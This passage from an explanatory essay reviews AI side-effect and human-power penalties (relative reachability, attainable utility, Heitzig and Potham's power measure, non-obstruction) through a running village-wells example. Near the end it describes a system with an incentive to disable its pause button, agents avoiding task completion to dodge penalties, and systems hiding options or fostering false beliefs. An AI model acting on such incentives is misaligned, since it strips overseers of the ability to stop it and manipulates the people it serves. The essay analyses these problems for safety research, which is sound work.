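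Most models are coarse for more ordinary reasons. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that every model of a complex real-world setting is incomplete, whether people write it or a machine learns it. For example, a self-driving car may splash pedestrians because its model doesn't include how much they mind. Some omissions are discovered only when a product reaches new users. Only after selling a robot vacuum cleaner in Asia did its makers discover that it could catch the hair of people sleeping on the floor, as happened to a woman in South Korea. Designers who have always had piped water could overlook village wells in much the same way.

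Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish between observing a change and recognizing it as a side effect. A robot may detect that it scratched a wall without any information that people mind scratches. Relative reachability can help with recognition because it counts every recorded loss, whether or not anyone has labelled it as harm, but it misses changes that the description of the world doesn't record.

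The way people build planning models adds to the problem. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that designers have often written the model and the goal together. Such a model may include only the effects that matter for reaching the goal. A model written for supplying water by pump might contain no facts about wells.

### Representative states

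A coarse description also reduces the computation that relative reachability requires. A world described by only twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues computed the reachability of every state from every other, which they acknowledge is practical only in gridworlds, and they suggest averaging over a set of representative states instead.

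If the designer picks those states at random, the last alternative is the one most likely to go unprotected. Suppose the sample contains ten states from the full description of the village. The penalty for ruining the east well first is 0 only if none of the ten has an intact east well, which happens about once in 1,000 samples. Once the other two wells are gone, the north well is protected only if the sample includes a state where it is the only one intact. One state in eight fits, so there is a (7/8)^10, or about 26%, chance that the sample contains none and the system can ruin the villagers' last well without penalty.

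Learning from experience can leave similar gaps. The gridworld agents started with a reachability score of 0 between any two different states, and the score rose only after the agent had seen moves that connected them. Losing access to a state the agent had never encountered therefore added nothing to the penalty. These agents could try irreversible actions during 9,000 practice episodes, but nobody would let a system repeatedly ruin a village's wells to learn what it could no longer reach afterwards.

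### One number for a whole screen

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility with a learned description that was about as coarse as possible. They used SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, each square of a grid holds a live or dead cell, whose next state depends on how many of its neighbours are live. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that earn no points. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

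The penalty used a single extra reward function, which they produced as follows:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the screen.
2. They shrank the images, reduced the colours to brightness, and trained a neural network to compress each image into one number that retained as much of the picture as possible.
3. They used that number as the extra reward, and the agent spent a million steps learning how much of it each action would allow it to collect.
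4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task, with an attainable utility penalty based on that extra reward.

The results varied by task. In the easiest building task, the agent caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. The figure was 39% in a task where new cells appeared at random, 63% in one with more green cells, and about 75% in one where the agent had to remove red cells. The agent earned more task reward than the unpenalized agent in the first two tasks, and less only in the task with more green cells.

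Compressing each image into a single number generally worked better than compressing it into 4, 16 or 64. The longer codes mostly increased side effects, probably because the agent found the resulting reward functions harder to learn. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single reward function was enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal will register the damage.

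If they are right, a very coarse description can register widespread damage but may miss a loss that leaves most goals as achievable as before, such as the closing of a well while the pump keeps running. The tests don't settle this, because the side-effect score didn't account for whether a pattern was the last of its kind.

The network learns a code that helps it rebuild the image, but a padlock covers so few pixels that the network can leave it out with hardly any loss of accuracy. The agent also saw only a window of 25 by 25 squares around itself. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's more distant effects may not show up in the values used to calculate the penalty.

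### Descriptions written by language models

Learned descriptions can also be far richer than hand-written ones. Klassen and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model may include many facts that the person who set the goal never considered, and that a planner could use those facts to find and avoid side effects. They add that this works only if the model has terms for the side effects. A system that develops its own vocabulary from images may lack those terms, so they want developers to train models on more effects than any one goal requires. People may also misunderstand a vocabulary they didn't write. For example, they may not know how small an object must be for the model to label it "small".

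Language models can produce such descriptions. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to turn raw observations into objects with attributes. A description in this form could list each well and the condition of its cover. But the paper uses its descriptions to estimate how close an agent is to its goal, and a description can do that well even if it leaves out everything the goal doesn't involve.

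*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful such descriptions are. The researchers gave five language models written accounts of situations and asked for formal models of who is involved, what each party can do and what happens as a result. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 formal models passed a strict check that they worked, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the researchers' own versions. The language models' main error in these games was adding things that didn't belong.

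Omission was the language models' main error in open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources. Four of the five models reproduced only 21% to 38% of the structure the researchers expected. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 72%, but less than half of what it included matched that structure.

These scores probably exaggerate the errors, because several models of one situation can be reasonable and the researchers set the expectations themselves. But disagreement between reasonable models is still a problem for a penalty. When the researchers changed only the country in one account, Llama 3.3 produced a model with 16 states instead of 8. Djaffal and colleagues point out that a system calculates reachability from the model, not from the situation, so a change in the model can change the result. They did not measure how such changes would affect a system's actions.

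Simple checks may not catch such errors. Of the 135 open-ended models, 105 passed an automated checklist of expected elements, even though the average structural agreement was low. A model could likewise include all three wells and still be wrong about whether anyone can reopen them.

Some recent penalties avoid describing states in this way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a penalty modelled on attainable utility, with scores that can come from smaller language models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays closer to attainable utility preservation. It calculates its penalty from the values of states in imagined situations and uses a stepwise inaction baseline. Under either method, the loss of an alternative affects the penalty only if it changes one of these scores or values.

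According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying agents that use software tools have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating finished agents. The paper also describes a standard that lets tool providers attach advisory labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", to their tools. These labels are another coarse description. A tool that padlocks a well destroys nothing, so its provider could honestly leave off the "destructive" label.

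Even a tool that only reads can remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases where looking at something prevents an agent from making a change it needs for the rest of the task. Recent evaluations of side effects in tool use concentrate on actions that change state, and treat unnecessary reading as a wasted step at worst.

### Too much detail

If a designer records everything to avoid omissions, losses of irrelevant details can nearly eliminate the penalty for ruining the wells, because each permanent loss under relative reachability halves the penalty for the next. If the system permanently crushes twenty recorded blades of grass on its way to the wells, ruining all three wells afterwards adds less than a millionth of the maximum penalty.

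The designer could instead average over only the states the system can still reach. Each blade of grass would then incur a penalty of 1/2, the same as a well, and any β high enough to protect the wells would strongly discourage the system from moving.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar incentive to do nothing in chaotic environments, where tiny differences grow into large ones. Almost every action there leads to a different future, so the designer may have to choose between a β that prevents all action and one that permits real harm. The incentive gets stronger as systems get better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions.

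Coarser features reduce the problem. For example, a system that forecasts demand for an online shop can use broad totals instead of modelling each customer. But some coarse features, such as the weather, are sensitive to tiny disturbances. Lindner and colleagues also expect that an advanced system might predict better with features it chose itself, which would leave the designer no control over how fine they are.

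A description of the village should therefore ignore individual blades of grass but distinguish a working well from a padlocked one. A blade of grass and a padlock are both small physical details, so choosing which to record requires knowing how the villagers get their water.

### Losing track of an alternative

A complete physical description can still miss the loss of an alternative that people no longer know about, as with the cups in the rearranged kitchen. An *epistemic side effect*, as Klassen and colleagues call it, can leave somebody ignorant, give them a false belief, or give them a true belief that leads them into trouble. Under their definition, only true beliefs count as knowledge, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. If the system moves the rope for the west well to another shed, the villagers still believe it is in the old one, but they no longer know where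 it is.

Klassen and colleagues tested a way to avoid some of these effects in a small simulated kitchen. A robot prepares a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to fetch what they need. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. Each action takes one point from whoever performs it. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × α × E[V(h; s)]

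Here s is the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen, and h is everything the person has observed. V is the total reward the person can expect from then on, E averages over the things the person might want, α sets the weight of the person's interests, and γ is the discount factor. V depends on both h and s because the person chooses actions based on h, but the results depend on s.

The researchers compared this robot with one that received no extra reward and one whose extra reward assumed that the person could see everything. The table shows how many additional points the person lost because of the robot's actions.

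| Test | No extra reward | Assumes the person sees everything | Considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B. The person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. The person wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D. A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E. A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

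In the first three tests, each robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right. The robot with no extra reward puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the person sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, where a person who did could reach it in fewer steps. The third robot gives up four points to return each item to where the person expects it. This worked in test C even though the robot didn't know that the person would check only one cupboard.

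In test D, the shortest path knocks over the warning sign, and the person then slips. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the work by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, explains why the second robot also fails. A person who could see everything would notice the wet floor without a sign, so the robot has no reason to go around the sign.

Relative reachability would assign almost no penalty for moving the dishes, because the robot knows where they are and can put them back. Adding people's knowledge to the description would not by itself change this. If the system lets the villagers forget where the west well is but can remind them at any time, the undiscounted penalty is 0, as it is for a padlock.

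The extra reward counts the person's knowledge only when it affects how well they do. While the pump is running, villagers get the same water whether or not they remember the wells, so the robot loses no reward by letting them forget. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot directly penalize false beliefs.

In Test E, the robot closes a cupboard so that the person won't find the expired food, eat it and get sick. This is helpful here, but the same incentive would lead a robot to hide any option it expects a person to use badly, even if its expectation is wrong.

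The experiments cover five small cases that the researchers designed to illustrate the idea. They wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the robot could see the whole kitchen. The earlier version suggests that a robot could instead simulate people with different goals and learn how each would act. The robot would then need to know what people can observe, and the method assumes that they have equivalent actions available. Real people also forget things and fail to draw conclusions. Klassen and colleagues suggest that language models might eventually help predict what people would believe.

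### Losing a skill

People can also lose an alternative because they no longer know how to use or maintain it. After twenty years with the pump, the villagers might have three sound wells and nobody who can repair a shaft. A description of the wells would show no change until one failed. Klassen and colleagues mention a broader version of this worry, which Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika called *enfeeblement*. In enfeeblement, people's know-how erodes as they delegate a growing number of important functions to machines.

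Even if the description includes the skill, the penalty works as it does for a padlock. Suppose the system could teach people to repair wells in 100 daily steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, losing the skill would incur about 63% of the penalty for a permanent loss. Without discounting, it would incur no penalty.

Some researchers don't regard the loss of a skill as a loss of power in itself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might disempower its users. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and other severe forms were rarer.

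Under this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS has not become less empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to perceive the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values.

The answer for the navigator is different under Emerson's theory, because the navigator now depends more on whoever operates the GPS satellites and has no fallback if the signal stops. The two accounts differ because Sharma and colleagues explicitly measure outcomes within a situation rather than people's capacities. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations. For both reasons, their low rates are not evidence that few users are becoming dependent.

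One pattern they found does involve a skill their definition covers. Some users asked the assistant for romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges and accepted them with little or no change. According to the study's summary of these conversations, the users did not learn to communicate independently.

Users' ratings were also more often positive for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than for conversations in general. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could learn from human feedback which states deserve more weight. But if people approve of the help at the time, their feedback may give little weight to the skills they would need to manage without it.

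## Does measuring other people's abilities directly close the gap?

Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility, argued in 2019 that an event has an impact on somebody when it changes how well they can achieve their goals. He thought researchers had been wrong to assume that impact depends on how much the state of the world changes. Losing a set of keys changes very little but can matter a great deal, while jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous change that mattered to no one. On Turner's account, objects and reachable states matter only because of what people can do with them, so weighting states by how much people care about them is an indirect way of measuring people's ability to achieve their goals.

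This suggests measuring what people can attain, but the attainable utility penalty measures what the AI system can attain. Turner expected the penalty to protect people indirectly, because a system that gains nothing by becoming more powerful has less reason to take abilities away from anyone else. Its designer doesn't have to know who those people are or what they want. That reasoning applies to a system that closes wells to gain power, but it doesn't help when the system's own abilities stay the same, as they nearly do when it padlocks a well and keeps the key.

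Other researchers have since measured people's abilities directly. Their measures can register a padlock, but most also count what people can do only with the system's help, so the scores can stay high while people's alternatives disappear.

### Leaving the kitchen usable

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that depends partly on how well others do after it has finished. While the agent works, it receives only its task reward, multiplied by a weight α₁. On the step that ends its task, it receives:

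final reward = α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × F(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves behind, and α₂ sets how much others count. F(s) depends on V(s), the total reward another agent can expect starting from s. In the simplest version, F is the average of V over the agents or goals that might come next. A second version uses the lowest V. A third caps V(s) at its value in the starting state, so the acting agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

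The researchers tested the simplest version in a simulated kitchen, with both weights set to 1. They compared it with an agent that received no extra reward and with one whose extra reward was based on its own abilities, as if it would do the next agent's task itself. Each cell of the table lists the extra steps the acting agent took, then the extra steps the next agent needed.

| Test | No extra reward | Uses its own abilities | Uses the next agent's abilities |
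|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 / can't finish | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Peanut | 0 / can't finish | 1 / can't finish | 2 / 0 |
| Salt | 0 / can't finish | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Cookies | 0 / 0 | 1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |

In Salad, an agent with no extra reward leaves the fridge open, and the remaining food spoils. The agent whose extra reward uses its own abilities closes the fridge, and so does the one whose reward uses the next agent's abilities. Whose abilities the reward uses makes no difference here because the acting agent and the next agent have the same ones.

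In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for most cooks, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The agent that considers its own abilities has no allergy, so it cleans without disinfecting, and the next cook can't prepare a meal.

In Salt, the next agent needs the salt shaker back on the shelves. The agent that considers its own abilities is tall and returns the shaker to the top shelf, so the shorter next agent needs an extra step to get it. In Cookies, both agents with an extra reward turn the oven on in advance, which saves the next agent two steps.

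A reward based on the agent's own abilities therefore prevented two of the three lockouts, those in Salad and Salt, while the considerate version prevented all three harms. The comparison left out the reference state that Krakovna and colleagues' full method uses. Including one would have removed the credit for preheating the oven, but it probably wouldn't have helped the cook with the allergy, because the reward would still have described what somebody without an allergy could do.

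The researchers also gave the considerate agent the correct value function for the next agent, an advantage that a real system would lack. The considerate agent's extra reward arrives only when its task ends, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent might avoid finishing to escape a penalty. They prove that it will finish if γ is 1, finishing is possible and it loses points at every step of its task. The proof doesn't cover a pump that earns points for each bucket and runs indefinitely.

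### The key to the mail room

Another version of the reward depends on which skills others can still use. It represents each skill as an *option*, which is a policy together with the set of states where someone can start following it. F(s) is the probability that, in state s, whoever comes next can start the option they want.

The researchers tested this with a mail room that needs a key. The acting agent collects a package and must then leave the key in one of three places, losing a point for each step. Five other agents may want a package later. Only two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in Room 1, the nearest place, where 40% of the others could use it. With α₂ at 5, it chose Room 2, where 80% could use it. It left the key in the common area, where everyone could use it, only when α₂ was 25.

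The acting agent could enter every room, so a measure of its own abilities would have differed little between the three places. But under the considerate reward, the agent also leaves the last person out unless α₂ is high. Serving one more agent in five adds about 1 point when α₂ is 5, so a longer detour isn't worth taking.

In the village, a designer could list four equally likely options, one for each of the three wells and one for the pump. Closing a well would then reduce F by 1/4, whether the system filled in the shaft or padlocked the cover. If the designer instead listed a single option, "get water", F would stay at 1 even if every well were closed, because people could still start that option at the pump.

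### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure meant to cover many possible goals, and they revised it in 2026. They want AI systems to increase this measure rather than merely avoid lowering it, though Heitzig and Potham say a designer could also use it as a limit on a system that has another task. In the 2026 version, a person's capability C to attain a goal g from state s is:

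C(s; g) = 1 if g holds in s, otherwise γ × E[C(next state; g)]

If the world reaches a final state where g doesn't hold, C is 0. The person's power, in bits, combines all the goals they might have:

power(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s; g)^ζ

Ignoring delay, a person who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable abilities count for more. With ζ at 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four outcomes they choose has 0 bits. The 2025 version uses the same sum but predicts people's behaviour differently.

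In both versions, E averages over what will happen, given how people behave and what the AI system will actually do. A goal that somebody can attain only with the system's help therefore counts as much as one they can attain alone. Suppose the system padlocks a well but opens it for anyone who asks. If asking takes one extra step and γ is 0.99, the goal of getting water contributes only 2% less to the sum.

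The 2025 experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of help. A simulated person stood behind a door they couldn't unlock, and the robot's only reward was for human power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The person no longer needed the robot after that. But a robot that kept the key and opened the door whenever the person asked would have scored nearly as well.

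The next table gives original hand calculations for one villager, with ζ = 2 and no delays. A well is closed if the villager can't open it and the system won't open it.

| Goals on the designer's list | Three wells open | Two open | One open | None open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, wash, water the garden, or use no water | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Draw water at the east well, the west well, the north well, or the pump | 2 bits | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
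| Cook, wash, water the garden, or use no water, with the pump off | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the first list, the villager's power stays at 2 bits even when every well is closed, so the measure can stay high while alternatives disappear. With the second list, the villager loses 0.42 bits when the first well is closed, 0.58 with the second and 1 with the third. Unlike the penalties under relative reachability, these losses grow as alternatives disappear. They are the same whether the wells are closed with padlocks or rubble.

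The second list works only because it names the wells, and adding unrelated goals to it can make the measured loss very small. If the villager can also attain a hundred such goals, closing each well takes away only about 0.014 bits. The system could also offset the closed wells by offering more at the pump. If the designer's list includes getting hot, chilled or sparkling water, a pump that supplies all three as well as plain water brings the villager back to 2 bits with every well closed.

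Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the measure by splitting some goals into more variants than others. Their alternative treats every state as a goal, which needs no list but again gives weight to details that nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion paper on how a system with this kind of objective could game the choice of goals. They don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

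Because the measure favors reliability, it can also rise when a weak alternative is lost. Suppose a villager can draw water from a well on 10% of days and from a pump on 90%, and drawing from each is a separate goal. If the system diverts groundwater so that the well never works and the pump always does, the sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.82 to 1, and so the villager's measured power rises too. The villager gets water more reliably, but has nothing to fall back on if the pump's owner withholds it.

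### Planning for the system's failure

Heitzig and Potham say that reducing people's dependence on the system would need "additional tweaks". They suggest making the system assume that at each step it has a chance δ of becoming defunct and doing nothing, either temporarily or for good. The 2025 paper says this "will prevent" policies that make people depend on the system too much, and the 2026 paper says it "should", but neither paper tests it.

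A hand calculation shows how it could work. Assume that the villager has 2 bits of power on days with water and 0 on days without. For one person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's long-term score is:

L = −log₂ E[Σ over days t of γ^t × 2^(−power on day t)]

When γ is 0.99 and the system assumes it will work forever, L is −4.64 whether the wells are open or closed. If the system instead assumes a 2% chance each day of failing permanently, L stays the same as long as one well is open, and the villager keeps 2 bits after the failure. If all three wells are closed, L drops to −6.23, a loss of 1.58 bits. Padlocking the wells has the same effect as ruining them, because a system that has failed can't unlock them.

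The chance of failure has to be high enough to matter within the period the system plans for. Heitzig and Potham recommend setting δ above 1 minus the discount factor, which is 1% here. At 0.1%, the loss would be only 0.35 bits. The system's model also has to be right about what failure involves. If it wrongly predicts that the pump will keep running by itself, the measured loss from closing the last well is again zero.

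A second proposal makes the system assume that it might later become corrupted and try to minimize human power. An open well offers little protection against a system that can close it at any time, so this assumption would give the system a reason both to leave the wells open and to limit its own control over them.

The 2025 version already contains a weaker safeguard. It assumes people choose their actions as if the system will do the worst thing it hasn't bindingly ruled out. If every well is closed and the system hasn't promised to keep the pump running, the modelled villager expects no more water from going to the pump than from staying at home, so may do either. That lowers the villager's power, and the system can raise it again by committing to run the pump. A binding commitment reduces the system's power in Emerson's sense, because the system can no longer withhold the water, but it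 doesn't help the villagers if the pump breaks.

Without such safeguards, dependence can make a system harder to stop. In one example from Heitzig and Potham, a person has a power of y while the system is active and x while it is paused. The system can disable its pause button, and it has more reason to do so when the gap between y and x is larger. With y at 100 and x at 90, it leaves the button working only if the chance that the person will pause it at a given step is below about 1 in 11. If x were 50, the limit under their equations would be about 1 in 100. A system that removed people's alternatives would therefore have a stronger reason to stop them from pausing it.

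### What people could do without the system

Turner proposed another comparison in 2020, called *non-obstruction*. A system is non-obstructive if, for every goal in a chosen set, a person pursuing that goal does at least as well with the system on as with it off. *Human Control* (2023) formalizes the idea and proves that it holds exactly when the system obeys the person and preserves the person's vigilance. Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about the problem, because calculating how well people would do for every goal without the system is extremely hard.

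Non-obstruction would not protect the wells unless the set of goals included keeping them open. The villagers can cook, wash and water their gardens with the pump on and the wells closed, just as they could have if the system had never arrived. If the comparison starts after the wells are closed, the system passes even more easily, because turning it off would leave the villagers with no water.

To register lost alternatives, a measure has to leave the system out of both sides of the comparison. It would compare what people could attain if the system stopped today with what they could have attained if it had stopped on the day it arrived. In the last row of the table, once every well is closed, these values are 0 bits and 2 bits. Improving the pump wouldn't affect the result, so the measure wouldn't discourage good service. Help that outlasts the system would count in the system's favour.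 Turner's examples include an AI that gives people a lot of money and then shuts itself off, which helps them with almost any goal, including opposite ones.

Designers using this measure would still have to decide what to assume about how people would react to the loss. If the village could buy another pump from an independent supplier, that should count as a real alternative. Restarting the same system shouldn't count, because the villagers would still depend on the same party.

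Researchers can sometimes look at how people work and estimate what they could do without a system. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance that replaces each AI-assisted step in a person's work with the steps an average user would have needed without the tool. The measure then calculates how much of the work the person handed over. Because it relies on an average user for comparison, it could give the same score to someone who has kept the skill and someone who has lost it.

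A more direct method is to test people after taking the tool away. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes randomized trials in which 1,222 people worked on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI assistance improved their results while they had it, but after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes they solved fewer problems without it, and in two of the three experiments they were more likely to give up. A measure that included the system's help would have recorded only the improvement. The effects were short-term, and no randomized trial has followed such abilities over years.

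Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring deployed systems by using their logs to compare how often people attain the goals they pursue with how often they would by chance. This could show that a system had stopped serving its users. But the logs come from periods when the system was running, so they can't show what its users could do without it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A system that considers people's abilities may protect one person by restricting another. In another test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gave the owner no weight crossed the garden, and one that gave the owner a little weight walked around it. At a weight of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

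Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the same small grid. They measured the bystander's empowerment as how much information the bystander's next three actions carry about the resulting state. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

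They argue that reachability measures miss some of these losses, because a state can stay reachable even when that depends entirely on someone else. Their measure depends on the bystander's own actions, so it would fall if closed wells meant that a villager's choices no longer made a difference. But it also takes the assistant's behaviour as given, so if an assistant held every key and granted every request, people would still have plenty of influence by this measure.

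The researchers tested one assistant that tried to increase the user's empowerment and another that tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
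| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way, and one stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the version that inferred goals repeatedly froze them whenever the two people were close together. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise.

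These percentages compare the assistant with one that acts at random, which can also freeze the bystander. The 27% in the last row may therefore partly reflect a worse baseline rather than a safer assistant. The figures also don't show how often the bystander would have been better off with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment. It made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize. They also say that with many bystanders, the assistant might not know what each of them can do.

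### Comparing people's losses

Adding up people's rewards raises the problem that one person's rewards may be on a much larger scale than another's, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using the probability of attaining a goal, which always lies between 0 and 1. They then combine everyone's power in a way that gives more weight to people who have little:

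total power = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξ × power)

When ξ is 1, a gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can never make up for reducing somebody from 1 bit to 0, but gains to several people can. If two neighbours each go from 1 bit to 3, the total rises even though a third villager has lost their last choice. To protect that choice against any gains by 99 neighbours who start with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be at least 6.6. The designer therefore has to decide how many people's gains can justify taking away somebody's last choice, and the answer depends on the size of the village.

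### Errors in the model of people

Measuring other people's abilities requires a model of those people, which relative reachability doesn't need. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong model may lead an agent to harm other people or ignore their needs. If the Peanut agent had wrongly assumed that the next cook had no allergy, it would have cleaned without disinfecting, like the agent that considered only its own abilities.

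In Heitzig and Potham's measure, the model also predicts how well people choose. They count this as an advantage over empowerment, because a system that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as possible, even if that were far more than anyone could handle. A system that maximizes their measure would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is higher for people who choose more reliably.

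But this also gives the system a reason to remove options when it predicts that people will choose badly. Suppose each of four water sources suits a different purpose, and β is 1.4, so the model predicts that a villager will pick the right source 57% of the time. With ζ at 2, the villager's measured power is highest with three sources, and closing one raises it from 0.40 to 0.43 bits. If the villager in fact always chooses correctly, closing that source reduces their power from 2 bits to 1.58.

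Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of people and their goals. Their planned safeguards include independent attempts to break the whole approach and tests with real people. A system with an accurate model could still manipulate people. In one of their examples, two people do better when each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, so the system has an incentive to encourage that false belief. They suggest penalizing the difference between what people expect each other to do and what the system predicts they will do.
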